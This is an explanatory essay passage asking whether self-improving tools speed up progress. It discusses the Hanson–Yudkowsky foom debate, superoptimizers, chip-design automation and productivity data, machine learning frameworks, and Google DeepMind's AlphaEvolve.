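*Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, compares the self-optimizing compiler to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The bond raises the person's income once, but compound growth requires them to keep reinvesting. One test for compounding is whether an extra $10,000 would make the person's later earnings grow faster. By the same test, a compiler that ran twice as fast would save GCC's developers some waiting, but they would hardly think of new optimizations twice as fast.

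Hanson objected more generally that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating, and that Yudkowsky's equations left out the usual parts of even simple economic models. He also asked what separated a "tremendous" effect from a merely "fractional" one. In his closing post he wrote that economies usually contain several such loops at once and still grow at a steady percentage rate. For a real foom, he argued, the loop would have to be much stronger than everything working against it, including diminishing returns.

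Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about what compilers do but disagreed about how much anyone can learn from a self-improvement loop that peters out. On Hanson's approach, compilers would be one more case of tools improving tools with no lasting jump in growth, so a claim that AI will be different needs strong evidence. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But he argues that dozens of factors have come and gone over millions of years, and growth has suddenly become much faster and stayed that way only three times. Yudkowsky thought compilers lacked what would matter in AI, an understanding of what a program is for and how to design a better one. If he is right, compilers' failure to set off explosive growth is no evidence about a system that has this understanding.

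Yudkowsky also made a bolder claim in his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a later summary, a process that is good at improving other processes should either level off or explode when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to progress at an ordinary human pace. GCC alone fits this, since it levels off at stage 2. But compilers and the people who write them, taken together, have made modest progress for decades. Yudkowsky could reply that this progress happens at a human pace because human brains, which the compiler can't improve, do the inventing.

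He didn't think adding to one's own list was enough either. His next example was EURISKO, a 1980s program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. EURISKO worked with rules of thumb, such as "investigate extreme cases", and could write new rules, including rules for changing other rules. It won a war game tournament without having played a human before. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, even with Lenat weeding out bad rules, and eventually he couldn't get it to improve any further.

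### Superoptimizers

Some compilers can also add to their own list. An ordinary optimizer applies rules that people wrote. A superoptimizer takes a short piece of code and searches for a cheaper piece that does exactly the same thing. Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *Souper*, describe a superoptimizer for LLVM that works like this:

1. Souper picks an instruction that computes a whole number and traces back through the instructions it depends on.
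2. It looks for a replacement, starting with the cheapest kind. It first tries a constant or one of the existing inputs, then a single new instruction, then two, and so on.
3. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for an input on which the original and the replacement give different results. If there is none, the two are equivalent.
4. If the replacement is cheaper, Souper puts it into the program.

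In one example, a function takes a number z and a condition. If the condition is true, it sets x to 3z and y to z. Otherwise it sets both to 2z. Then it adds x and y. The sum is 4z either way, and Souper finds that one instruction can replace the calculation by moving the binary digits of z two places left.

The solver makes such a search trustworthy. Massalin's early superoptimizer relied on a probabilistic test, which could miss a rare input on which the two pieces of code differed. *Superoptimization of WebAssembly Bytecode* (2020) explains that solvers later became fast and reliable enough to check the alternatives efficiently.

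Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper while compiling LLVM itself. Souper found about 7,900 distinct optimizations, many of which LLVM couldn't perform, and applied them 85,000 times. A compiler's own source code thus supplied thousands of new entries for the list of optimizations, whereas GCC's three builds cannot add any.

The resulting version of Clang, the C and C++ compiler built on LLVM, was 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower. Earlier versions of Souper had produced a speedup, and the researchers didn't know why this one made Clang slower. Compiling a program with Souper for the first time often took 5 to 25 times as long as usual. Once Souper had stored its discoveries, compiling LLVM took about nine minutes, compared with eight without Souper.

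Even a reliable speedup would bring steeply diminishing returns. Souper has 51 kinds of instruction, so allowing one more instruction in the replacement multiplies the number of candidates in an exhaustive search by roughly 50. The search would need about 22 successive speedups of 20 percent to go one instruction further in the same time. Yudkowsky's example, in which 20 percent more searching brings 20 percent more improvement, assumes much higher returns.

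Better methods can avoid much of this work. Souper's solver can rule out many candidates without trying each one, although in the worst case it does no better than a plain search. *PrediPrune* (2025) uses machine learning to discard candidates before they reach the solver. But people devised both methods. Souper searches for more efficient ways to carry out a few instructions, and a new search method is far too large a change for it to find. Its search also stops at loads from memory and floating-point instructions.

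A superoptimizer must also prove that its changes leave a program's output the same, and a compiler's output is machine code. Rewriting a compiler's own instructions could therefore make the compiler faster, but it wouldn't improve the code the compiler produces, except where the compiler had been running out of time. Better code has to come from the stored replacements or from people. Developers of LLVM and of Microsoft's Visual C++ studied some of Souper's suggestions and added them to their compilers by hand.

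Dropping the proof would allow a much wider search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, can look for programs that do a job better instead of ones that do exactly the same job, but people then have to supply a way to score the results.

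## Chip design software

Chip design software is part of a longer feedback loop than a compiler that translates itself. Engineers use it to design processors, and later versions of the software run on those processors, which give it more speed and memory. The software also took over a wider range of skilled work than compilers did, including most of the drawing, the wiring and much of the checking that went into a chip in the 1970s. By one estimate, an engineer's yearly output rose 300-fold in the two decades after 1990. Over much the same period, companies put more engineers on each project, and the added engineers mostly looked for mistakes.

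### From specification to factory

Making a chip takes roughly seven steps, which overlap in practice. Take a small circuit that keeps a running total, as an electricity meter does. On each tick of a clock, it adds a new number to the total.

Engineers first write a specification, which sets out what the circuit must do, how fast it must run and how much power it may use. For the meter, they would decide how large a total it must hold and what happens when the total exceeds that limit. Before about 1980 engineers wrote specifications in prose and diagrams, and they mostly still do. They can now use software to simulate a rough model of the chip and compare options, but people still choose what to build and which ready-made blocks to buy.

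Next they describe the circuit exactly. This used to mean drawing a schematic that showed every gate or transistor and its connections. Engineers now write code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. They usually work at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means stating what number each register, a small store inside the chip, will hold after each tick. The running total takes one line:

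`always @(posedge clk) total <= total + x;`

The register `total` increases by x at each tick. People have written most such code by hand, and they decide how to split a long calculation across several ticks.

The line doesn't mention any gates. Engineers once worked these out by hand, using algebra and tables. Adding one column of two binary numbers takes three inputs, a digit from each number and the carry from the column before. The column's digit in the sum is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. A 32-digit adder can chain 32 copies of this circuit, but a carry may then have to pass through all 32 before the sum is right. Faster adders work out the carries in parallel but use more gates. A logic synthesis program now chooses among such designs, simplifies the logic and picks gates from the factory's library. People set the clock speed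 and rewrite the code if the program can't produce a circuit that reaches it.

The gates then need positions on the silicon. Layout designers used to draw the transistors to scale and move the shapes around until they fitted. Placement software looks for positions that keep connected gates close together, because long wires are slow and waste power. It can't try every arrangement. Ten gates can fill ten slots in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 gates can fill 20 slots in about 2.4 billion billion. The software uses heuristics, methods that usually find a good answer without proving it is the best. Engineers often still decide where to put the largest blocks, such as memories.

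Routing adds the wires in layers of metal above the gates. Layout designers used to draw these by hand too, and a late change could force them to redraw a large area. A routing program now finds paths for millions of wires so that no two touch. If too many wires need to cross the same spot, an engineer may have to move a block or change the program's settings.

Checking continues throughout the design process. In the 1970s engineers examined large plots of the layout by eye, and sometimes built the circuit out of separate components to see whether it worked. Programs now check every gap in the layout against the factory's rules, confirm that the layout matches the intended circuit and add up the delays along each path. On a chip with a 1 GHz clock, a signal generally has a billionth of a second to get from one register to the next. Other programs simulate the design on test inputs. People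 still choose most of the tests and have to work out whether the code describes the circuit they wanted.

The factory prints each layer of the layout through a mask, a kind of stencil for light. Workers once cut an enlarged pattern into plastic film, which a camera shrank. Software now prepares the masks and alters the shapes to compensate for how light blurs them. People decide when a design is ready for tape-out, the step of sending it to the factory.

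### Mead, Conway and logic synthesis

Large companies had software for parts of this work before 1980, including placement and routing. But layout still depended heavily on knowing a particular factory's manufacturing process. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center reduced this knowledge to a short list of rules, which they published in their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980).

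Mead and Conway expressed every minimum width and gap as a multiple of a single length, λ (lambda). A metal wire might have to be 3λ wide and 3λ away from the next one. If λ is 2 micrometers, the wire is 6 micrometers wide. When the factory improves and λ falls to 1 micrometer, the same layout shrinks to a quarter of its area, and nobody has to redraw it.

These rules wasted some space because they had to be safe for many factories, but they let people who had never worked in a factory design a chip, much as FORTRAN let scientists write their own programs. Conway taught the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978. The next year, students at several universities sent in their designs over a computer network, and a factory made them on shared wafers. The rules also let programmers write software that checked or produced a layout without building in one company's private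 methods.

Commercial logic synthesis followed in the late 1980s, notably from Synopsys, founded in 1986. An engineer who changed a line of code could get new gates within hours instead of working them out again by hand. Specialists could often still design smaller or faster circuits by hand. Companies kept doing this for critical parts of processors, but for most circuits the time saved mattered more than the lost speed.

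### Gates per engineer

The chip industry used to publish a joint forecast of its technical needs, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated, at the request of the ITRS, how many logic gates one engineer could design in a year after each new tool or method. The figures below come from ITRS's *Design* (2011) and start in 1990, the year it gives for RTL design.

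| Year | New tool or method | Gates per engineer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | RTL design (starting point) | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams run placement and routing software themselves | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block all the way from code to layout | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Linked tools from synthesis to finished layout | 91,000 |
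| 2003 | Linked tools for checking RTL code | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modeling above the level of RTL | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of blocks with over a million gates | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processors on one chip | 1,200,000 |

Output per engineer rose 300-fold in all. The three kinds of reuse account for a factor of about 18, and repeating identical processors for another factor of two. One change in the table was organizational, having an engineer follow a block from start to finish. The remaining four entries, which are closest to what people usually mean by automation, multiply to a factor of about five.

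This division is only rough, because engineers need software to fit old blocks into a new chip. But most of the growth in the table came from engineers designing a smaller share of each chip's gates from scratch. An engineer who adds a finished processor with a million gates gets credit for all of them, although neither the engineer nor the software designed them that year.

The unit has other problems. The vendor Numetrics found little correlation between the number of transistors on a chip and the effort of designing it. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, take far more work per transistor than digital ones. For 1999, a Japanese industry group arrived at 360,000 gates a year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, between six and twelve times what Gartner/Dataquest found for the same kind of work.

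### A bill nobody would have paid

The roadmap also estimated what a chip would have cost to design without the newer tools and methods. ITRS's *Design* (2001) uses the example of a chip with three million logic gates for a handheld organizer. It estimates a design cost of $15.1 million, compared with $342.4 million without the table's post-1990 tools and methods. By 2011 the example was a chip with 48.9 million gates for a portable consumer device. Its hardware design cost an estimated $25.7 million, compared with about $7.7 billion using the old methods.

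These savings are the productivity figures expressed in dollars. An engineer designed 300 times as many gates in 2011 as in 1990, and $7.7 billion is 300 times $25.7 million. The chip would have taken about 12,200 engineer-years at the 1990 rate, compared with about 41 at the 2011 rate.

No company would have spent $7.7 billion designing a chip for a portable gadget. At the 1990 rate, $25.7 million would have paid for a chip of about 163,000 gates, and a company would probably have built a chip of roughly that size, or bought a standard processor and written software for it. ITRS similarly warned that without new tools, costs would become prohibitive or designers would have to settle for less valuable chips.

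The $7.7 billion is therefore a poor estimate of how much money the software saved, and the roughly 12,200 missing engineer-years can't simply be counted as work that machines did, because nobody would have done most of that work without the new tools. The comparison also leaves out everything that design software had achieved by 1990, because its scenario without new tools still includes RTL design.

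### Chips grew faster than productivity

According to NISTEP, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, the number of transistors on a chip rose by 58 percent a year while design productivity rose by only 21 percent, despite the spread of design automation. At those rates, a company that had to design every new transistor would need 31 percent more engineers each year and about 14 times as many after a decade.

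This didn't happen. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recalls that the industry consortium SEMATECH similarly warned in 1997 that manufacturing capability was growing at about 40 percent a year and design productivity at about 20 percent. Even at these lower rates, designing chips would take nearly five times as many engineers after ten years. Yet Foster observes that the industry never felt the effects.

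The roadmap's table suggests that reuse was part of the explanation. With reused blocks included, gates per engineer grew by an average of 31 percent a year from 1990 to 2011, compared with the 21 percent in the warning. Memory also helped, because it fills a large area of many chips with copies of one small cell. Both let companies use the extra transistors without paying people to design each one.

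Chip companies hired more engineers, mostly verification engineers, who check that a design does what it should. Siemens EDA's *Part 8*, an article on its 2022 industry survey, reports that the average peak number of design engineers on a chip project grew by 2.7 percent a year from 2007 to 2022, or about half in total. The number of verification engineers grew by 6.2 percent a year, to about two and a half times its 2007 level.

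### The search for mistakes

Checking a chip is hard because the number of possible situations grows quickly. A program that tried a billion pairs of inputs a second would need about 585 years to test every pair for a 32-bit adder. Solvers like the one in Souper can prove an adder correct without trying every pair. A whole processor is much harder to check, since its behavior depends on what it has done before and on the software it is running.

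Mistakes are also expensive. A software company can send out a correction, but a chip company may have to pay for new masks and wait again for the factory to make the chips. In 2001 the ITRS put the cost of masks and related test equipment at about $1 million. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for the masks alone in one of the newest manufacturing processes.

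By 2001, some microprocessor teams had two verification engineers for every design engineer. In the 2022 survey, most of the industry had about equal numbers of each, though processor teams sometimes had five verification engineers for every design engineer. Design engineers themselves spent 49 percent of their time on verification. At that rate, a team with equal numbers of each would spend about three-quarters of its engineering time on verification, if its verification engineers did nothing else.

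The share of project time spent on verification has changed less. It averaged 53 percent in 2018, little different from 2012, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report*. The latest survey, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, found that it was still roughly half and that most projects were behind schedule. Verification software improved a great deal over those years, but the difficulty of verifying chips grew at a similar pace.

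First-silicon success, in which the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production, has become rare. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that about 30 percent of projects historically achieved it, before the figure fell to 24 percent and then 14 percent. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5 percent of the respondents working on custom chips reported it.

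Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it has an interest in these results. It wrote the questions and analyzed the answers for the 2024 study, and the Wilson Research Group carried out the survey. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the company left its own customer list out of the sample to avoid bias.

The long decline is also less certain than it looks. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the survey stopped recruiting from industry lists in 2024 and began using a commercial provider of respondents, so earlier and later results aren't directly comparable. The 2024 report, however, describes a sample drawn from industry lists. The fall from 24 to 14 percent coincides with the reported change. The fall from 14 to 5 percent came later, but the 2026 survey had only 320 participants working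 on custom chips, so 5 percent is 16 people.

Foster notes that chips now combine many processors with their own software, safety functions and security features, but he doesn't blame any single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail even though every block passed its tests, because the blocks interact in ways nobody had examined. Reuse may add to this problem, because an engineer can copy a finished block in an afternoon, but each new combination needs checking.

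Some of the work moved from hardware to software. In the roadmap's 2011 example, the hardware cost $25.7 million and writing the chip's software cost another $14.1 million. From 2007 to 2010, software had cost more than hardware.

### Why better chips didn't make progress accelerate

Each generation of processors gave design software more computing power, and engineers used that software to design the next generation. Unlike GCC's three builds, which stop after one round, this loop has run for decades. It helped chips improve rapidly, but the improvement didn't keep speeding up.

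One reason is that better chips made the next design problem larger. If the number of gates doubles and a placement program's work grows as the number of gates to the power 1.5, the program has 2.8 times as much work to do. Even on a computer that is twice as fast, it takes 1.4 times as long as before, so programmers have to find better methods just to hold the running time steady.

Other parts of the loop hardly benefited from faster computers. Factories still needed weeks or months to make a chip. Making transistors smaller required new materials, light sources and machines, which engineers had to build and test. Design software mainly helped companies use the transistors that factories could already make. From the mid-2000s, heat also kept processor clock speeds from rising as they had before, so developers could no longer count on their design programs running much faster on each new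 machine unless they rewrote them.

Improving chips also took steadily more researchers. Moore's Law is the best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They estimate that doubling transistor density on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35 percent a year throughout, so they conclude that each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7 percent a year.

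Bloom and his co-authors based the 18 on research spending at chip companies and their suppliers, divided by the wages of skilled workers, rather than on a count of people. Some of that spending went on things other than density, such as designing products or reducing power use, and some paid for rival companies to solve the same problems separately. Both would make research look less productive even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

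Another objection is that measuring progress in percentages treats going from two billion transistors to four billion the same as going from 2,000 to 4,000. If one counts transistors added per researcher instead, productivity has soared. Bloom and his co-authors chose percentages because economists measure growth that way. Percentages are also more useful for the question of a research explosion, because an explosion needs the doublings to come faster, and here they came at a steady pace while the research effort rose 18-fold.

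Chips are therefore a better test than compilers of whether a high automation share and a feedback loop are enough for an explosion. The loop was real and lasted for decades, but nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without the software. In 2011 ITRS predicted that the industry's long run of progress would break if new design tools did not appear. The loop may have been strong, but no stronger than the growing difficulty of the work. Hanson thought a real foom would have to overcome that balance. People who think that doubling every two years for half a century counts as an explosion will reject the example.

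### Layout with no human in the loop

In 2017 the US military research agency DARPA announced a program called Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA). Its goal was software that would turn a description of a circuit into a finished layout within 24 hours, with "no human in the loop", so that people without layout experience could use it.

The best-known result is OpenROAD, a free set of programs developed by a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego. It takes RTL code through synthesis, placement and routing to a layout file, and people have used it to make working chips, mostly with older manufacturing processes. The programs can run without human help, but engineers who need the fastest or smallest possible chip generally still use commercial tools and spend time adjusting the settings and rerunning them.

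Google tried machine learning on one part of placement, the arrangement of large blocks. In 2021 its researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could arrange the blocks in under six hours, as well as or better than human engineers. Google has used the program, later named AlphaChip, for its own AI processors. Kahng and colleagues at San Diego tried to reproduce the work and found in 2023 that older methods often did better. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, in which the program practices on other chips first, and had used too little computing power. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, lists pre-training as part of AlphaChip's method. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Google hasn't published the processor designs it used.

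Newer systems use language models to operate the whole set of tools. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe one built by their company, Verkor. They gave it a 219-word specification for a simple processor, along with manuals, a program that simulates the processor's correct behavior, and the OpenROAD scripts. It produced a layout within twelve hours.

Design Conductor did several jobs that engineers had kept until then:

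1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing example instructions through the processor.
2. It wrote the Verilog code for each part, along with tests.
3. It ran test programs and compared the results with the simulator's. One comparison exposed a bug in which the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped.
4. It ran placement and routing, read the timing reports and changed the code to shorten the slowest paths.

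The processor reached 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz. According to Verkor's comparison, it performs about as well as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Nobody has manufactured it, and this layout couldn't be manufactured directly because it assumes a manufacturing process that is only a model for research and teaching.

The system's mistakes show how much it relied on the older software. At one point it wrongly reasoned that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter path for the signals, but Verilog describes circuits whose parts all operate at once. It corrected the mistake using the timing reports. It also needed a very tight specification. Without a stated limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced human architects would remain "critical".

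Two months later Verkor reported that a new version, using AI models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times larger. In about 80 hours it designed an accelerator for language models based on TurboQuant, a compression method Google announced in March. The accelerator compresses the stored data that a language model reads for each new word and does part of the calculation on that data. Some people had objected that the earlier processor was an easy test because the AI models' training data might have included similar designs. Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant, so that objection is less persuasive here.

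AI systems were now designing hardware to run AI systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had done this on a small scale by simplifying a circuit for Google's processors. But people had chosen the compression method, clock speed and precision of the stored data for Design Conductor's design, and had told it to leave out all error handling. Design Conductor fitted the design onto a reconfigurable chip in software, and did not make a new chip. Testing was again the bottleneck. With few servers available, it could simulate the full model on only 64 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, whereas Verkor wanted to test on about 32,000.

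Verkor sells this technology and reported its results itself. Most of the industry is using AI more cautiously. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants said they used AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent said it was broadly integrated. The survey's definition of AI included older machine learning and optimization methods. The main obstacles were fitting AI into existing tools, getting good data and trusting the results.

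Forecasts of the speedup differ widely. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026), an opinion paper, calls fully autonomous design inevitable and predicts it will be "tens to hundreds of times faster" than design with people involved. Verkor expects teams of experts using its system to finish the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, about six times faster.

Manufacturing time limits how much any such system can speed up a chip project. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and three to manufacture. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the whole project takes a little over three months, which is about eight times faster. If the first version has a fault and the factory must make a second, the project takes just over six months instead of 30, and the speedup drops to less than five times. In the 2026 survey, 95 percent of custom chip respondents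 did not report success with the first version.

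## The tools of machine learning research

Compilers and chip design software changed the work of programmers and engineers in general, while other tools automated parts of AI research itself. Researchers once worked out by hand the formulas that a neural network learns from, but since the 2010s software has done almost all of this for them. More recently, Google used its Gemini language models to speed up one of the programs used to train new Gemini models. This made the program 23 percent faster and shortened training as a whole by 1 percent.

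### Automatic differentiation

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program runs the network on an example, measures the error and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. To find that direction, the program calculates how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. This rate is a derivative, and the list of derivatives for all the parameters is the gradient.

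Researchers used to derive a new model's gradient on paper and then write code to compute it. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes this as slow and prone to error.

A two-step model is enough to show the work. The first step makes a prediction, u = wx + b, where x is the input and w and b are parameters. The second step squares the difference between the prediction and the correct answer t, which gives the error E = (u − t)². Suppose x is 2, t is 5, w is 3 and b is 1. The prediction is then 7 and the error is 4.

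By hand, a researcher would put the first formula into the second, giving E = (wx + b − t)², and differentiate it once for each parameter:

- For w, the derivative is 2(wx + b − t)x, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
- For b, it is 2(wx + b − t), which is 2 × 2 = 4.

The reverse method runs the model forward and keeps the intermediate results. Then it works backward from the error, using only the derivative of each separate step. The software already contains these derivatives, so the method doesn't need a formula for the whole model.

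| Direction | Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Prediction u | 3 × 2 + 1 | 7 |
| Forward | Error E | (7 − 5)² | 4 |
| Backward | Effect of u on E | 2 × (7 − 5) | 4 |
| Backward | Effect of w on E | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Backward | Effect of b on E | 4 × 1 | 4 |

Both methods give derivatives of 8 and 4. If the training program subtracts a hundredth of each derivative from the corresponding parameter, w becomes 2.92 and b becomes 0.96. The prediction falls to 6.8 and the error to 3.24.

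The reverse method saves the most work when the model changes. If the researcher inserts a third step between the first two, both handwritten formulas become wrong. The software records the extra step and does one more multiplication when it works backward. Because it records whatever operations the program performs, it can also handle loops and branches, which are awkward to write as a single formula.

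The reverse method also takes little computation, typically two to three times as many operations as the model itself, however many parameters there are. A cruder approach is to nudge each parameter in turn and run the model again, which takes a million extra runs for a million parameters. For a test function with 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that nudging took about 29 times as long as running the function once, while the reverse method took about twice as long. The main drawback of the reverse method is that its intermediate results take up memory.

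Automatic differentiation was not new when AI researchers adopted it. Seppo Linnainmaa described the reverse method in 1970, and Bert Speelpenning wrote the first program that applied it automatically in 1980. Backpropagation, the special case used for neural networks, became popular after 1986, but researchers often coded it by hand for each kind of model, even though software could have done nearly all of this work. More than thirty years after Speelpenning's program, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that people in the field still made "scant use" of the available tools.

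In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler, a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, writes that Theano, an early tool of this kind, and its successors made neural networks accessible to far more people. He credits this wider access, together with huge datasets and graphics processors (GPUs), with setting off the boom in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

Automatic differentiation probably did more to spread deep learning than to start it. Much of the boom followed from a network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, and Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with two colleagues, wrote his own GPU code for it. Two years later, Baydin and Pearlmutter still saw little use of automatic differentiation tools.

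### Frameworks and their compilers

A framework combines automatic differentiation with ready-made network layers, training routines and code for GPUs. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in 2016, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024).

In Theano and early versions of TensorFlow, researchers had to describe a model in a mini-language before the framework could run it. This let the software simplify the whole calculation in advance, but it made loops clumsy and mistakes hard to trace. PyTorch instead records the operations of an ordinary program as it runs, so researchers don't have to use a mini-language.

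Frameworks also spared most researchers from writing GPU code for common operations. Later, Hugging Face's Transformers library let them download models that others had already trained. Researchers who once would have built and trained a network from scratch could now choose a model, prepare data for it and test the results. As in chip design, much of the labor saved came from reusing existing work.

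Each operation on a GPU runs as a kernel, a small program for that hardware. Suppose a network multiplies two large arrays entry by entry, adds a third and replaces any negative results with zero. Three separate kernels would read five arrays from memory and write three back. A single combined kernel would read three and write one, which halves the traffic. Compilers for neural networks, such as Google's XLA, combine kernels like this automatically and translate the model into instructions for the hardware.

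People still write kernels by hand where the compiler's version is too slow, just as programmers kept writing assembly code after FORTRAN. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the central calculation in most language models, is a well-known example. Most researchers stopped writing low-level code, but kernel engineering became a specialty.

These tools may also have slowed some research down. *The Grand Illusion* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that inflexible kernels and limited programming options hold back new ideas. Researchers can test an idea at once if it fits the existing kernels, but otherwise they may have to write a new kernel first or put up with very slow training, and may well choose a different project.

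Measurements of the tools' overall effect on research speed are hard to find. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranks frameworks by how many users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred them, which measures popularity. A fair comparison would be difficult anyway, because most of the field switched within a few years, while computers were getting faster and many more people were entering AI research. Toner and colleagues say that some companies now track how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of error. That can show how quickly training methods improve, but not how much of the improvement came from better tools.

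### Searching for settings and designs

Before training starts, researchers have to choose certain settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step (a hundredth in the example above). They used to adjust these mostly by experience and trial and error, since testing a choice usually meant training the network again.

The simplest search program tries every combination, so four settings with five possible values each require 625 training runs. Bayesian methods use the results so far to predict which combination to try next. Multi-fidelity methods give many combinations a short trial and continue with the best ones.

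Suppose a full training run takes 64 hours and there are 64 combinations to compare. Training them all in full would take 4,096 hours. A search could instead train all 64 for one hour, the best 16 for three more hours, the best four for another 12 and the best one for the remaining 48. This takes 208 hours, about a twentieth as long, although it may discard a combination that starts slowly and would have performed best.

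Drexler writes that advances in these methods often cut the computation needed by a factor of ten or more compared with trying every combination. But an experienced researcher would never have run all 625 trials, so the comparison overstates the saving, as it did for chip design. The figure also covers only computation, so it doesn't show how much sooner researchers finished their projects. They still had to decide which settings to vary, over what range, and what counted as a good result.

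Architecture search applies similar methods to the structure of the network. If each of ten layers can be one of five types, there are about 9.8 million possible networks. Researchers no longer have to compare designs one by one, but they have to list the parts the search can use and choose a search method. The list limits what the search can find. Google researchers devised the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. A search could have found it only if someone had already listed the right parts. Drexler says that architecture search can find effective versions of new model concepts, but people still have to come up with those concepts.

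### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, doesn't need a fixed menu. Gemini models propose changes to a program's code, and those changes can be anything they are able to write. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts.
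2. Gemini models read them and propose changes. A fast model produces many ideas, and a stronger one produces fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The most promising ones go into the database for later rounds.

Google applied this to a kernel that multiplies matrices (large tables of numbers) during Gemini's training. The chip's fast memory can't hold whole matrices, so the kernel works on small blocks called tiles. If the two matrices are 1,024 by 1,024 and the tiles are 64 by 64, the kernel fetches each number 16 times. With 128-by-128 tiles, it fetches each number eight times, but tiles that are too large won't fit in the fast memory.

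The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the calculations that come before and after. Engineers either wrote a rule for choosing it or ran a separate search for every new shape. Google had AlphaEvolve write a better rule. The company collected matrix shapes from real use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on and kept the rest for testing. A bad rule could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong, because tiling changes only how the kernel divides the work.

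The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports that the new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The paper doesn't say how much of the training time the kernel took up, but the two figures imply that it was about 5 percent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19 percent less time, and 19 percent of 5 percent is about 1 percent.

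In a training run of 100 days, for example, the kernel would have taken about 5.3 days, and the new rule would have cut this to 4.3. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only 5.3 days, an instance of Amdahl's law. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

The savings in engineers' time were much larger. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with days of automated experiments. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks rather than months. Both figures come from Google, and neither document reports how long people spent setting up the experiment.

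Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in its TPUs, the company's AI processors. AlphaEvolve found a small change to the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits, and Google's designers checked it and included it in an upcoming chip. But according to the white paper, the synthesis software independently found the same improvement. The finished chip may therefore have gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve's change.

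Two other results were more useful:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. The percentage is small, but it applies to everything Google runs there.
- AlphaEvolve sped up one version of the FlashAttention kernel by 32 percent, working on code that a compiler had already optimized. It checked its changes on random inputs, as Massalin's superoptimizer had, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input.

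A compiler that compiles itself gains only speed, whereas a better Gemini model should also make AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements. Google tested this indirectly by running AlphaEvolve with only a small language model on a set of matrix multiplication problems, which gave clearly worse results. The full system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method previously known for this case, which dates from 1969.

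Better ideas can therefore pass around this loop, which Yudkowsky thought a strong loop would require. The loop was still weak in 2025, because most of the improvement in each new Gemini model came from elsewhere. Cutting training time by 1 percent frees some computing power for a slightly larger model or a few more experiments, but that would hardly make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement.

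### Later systems

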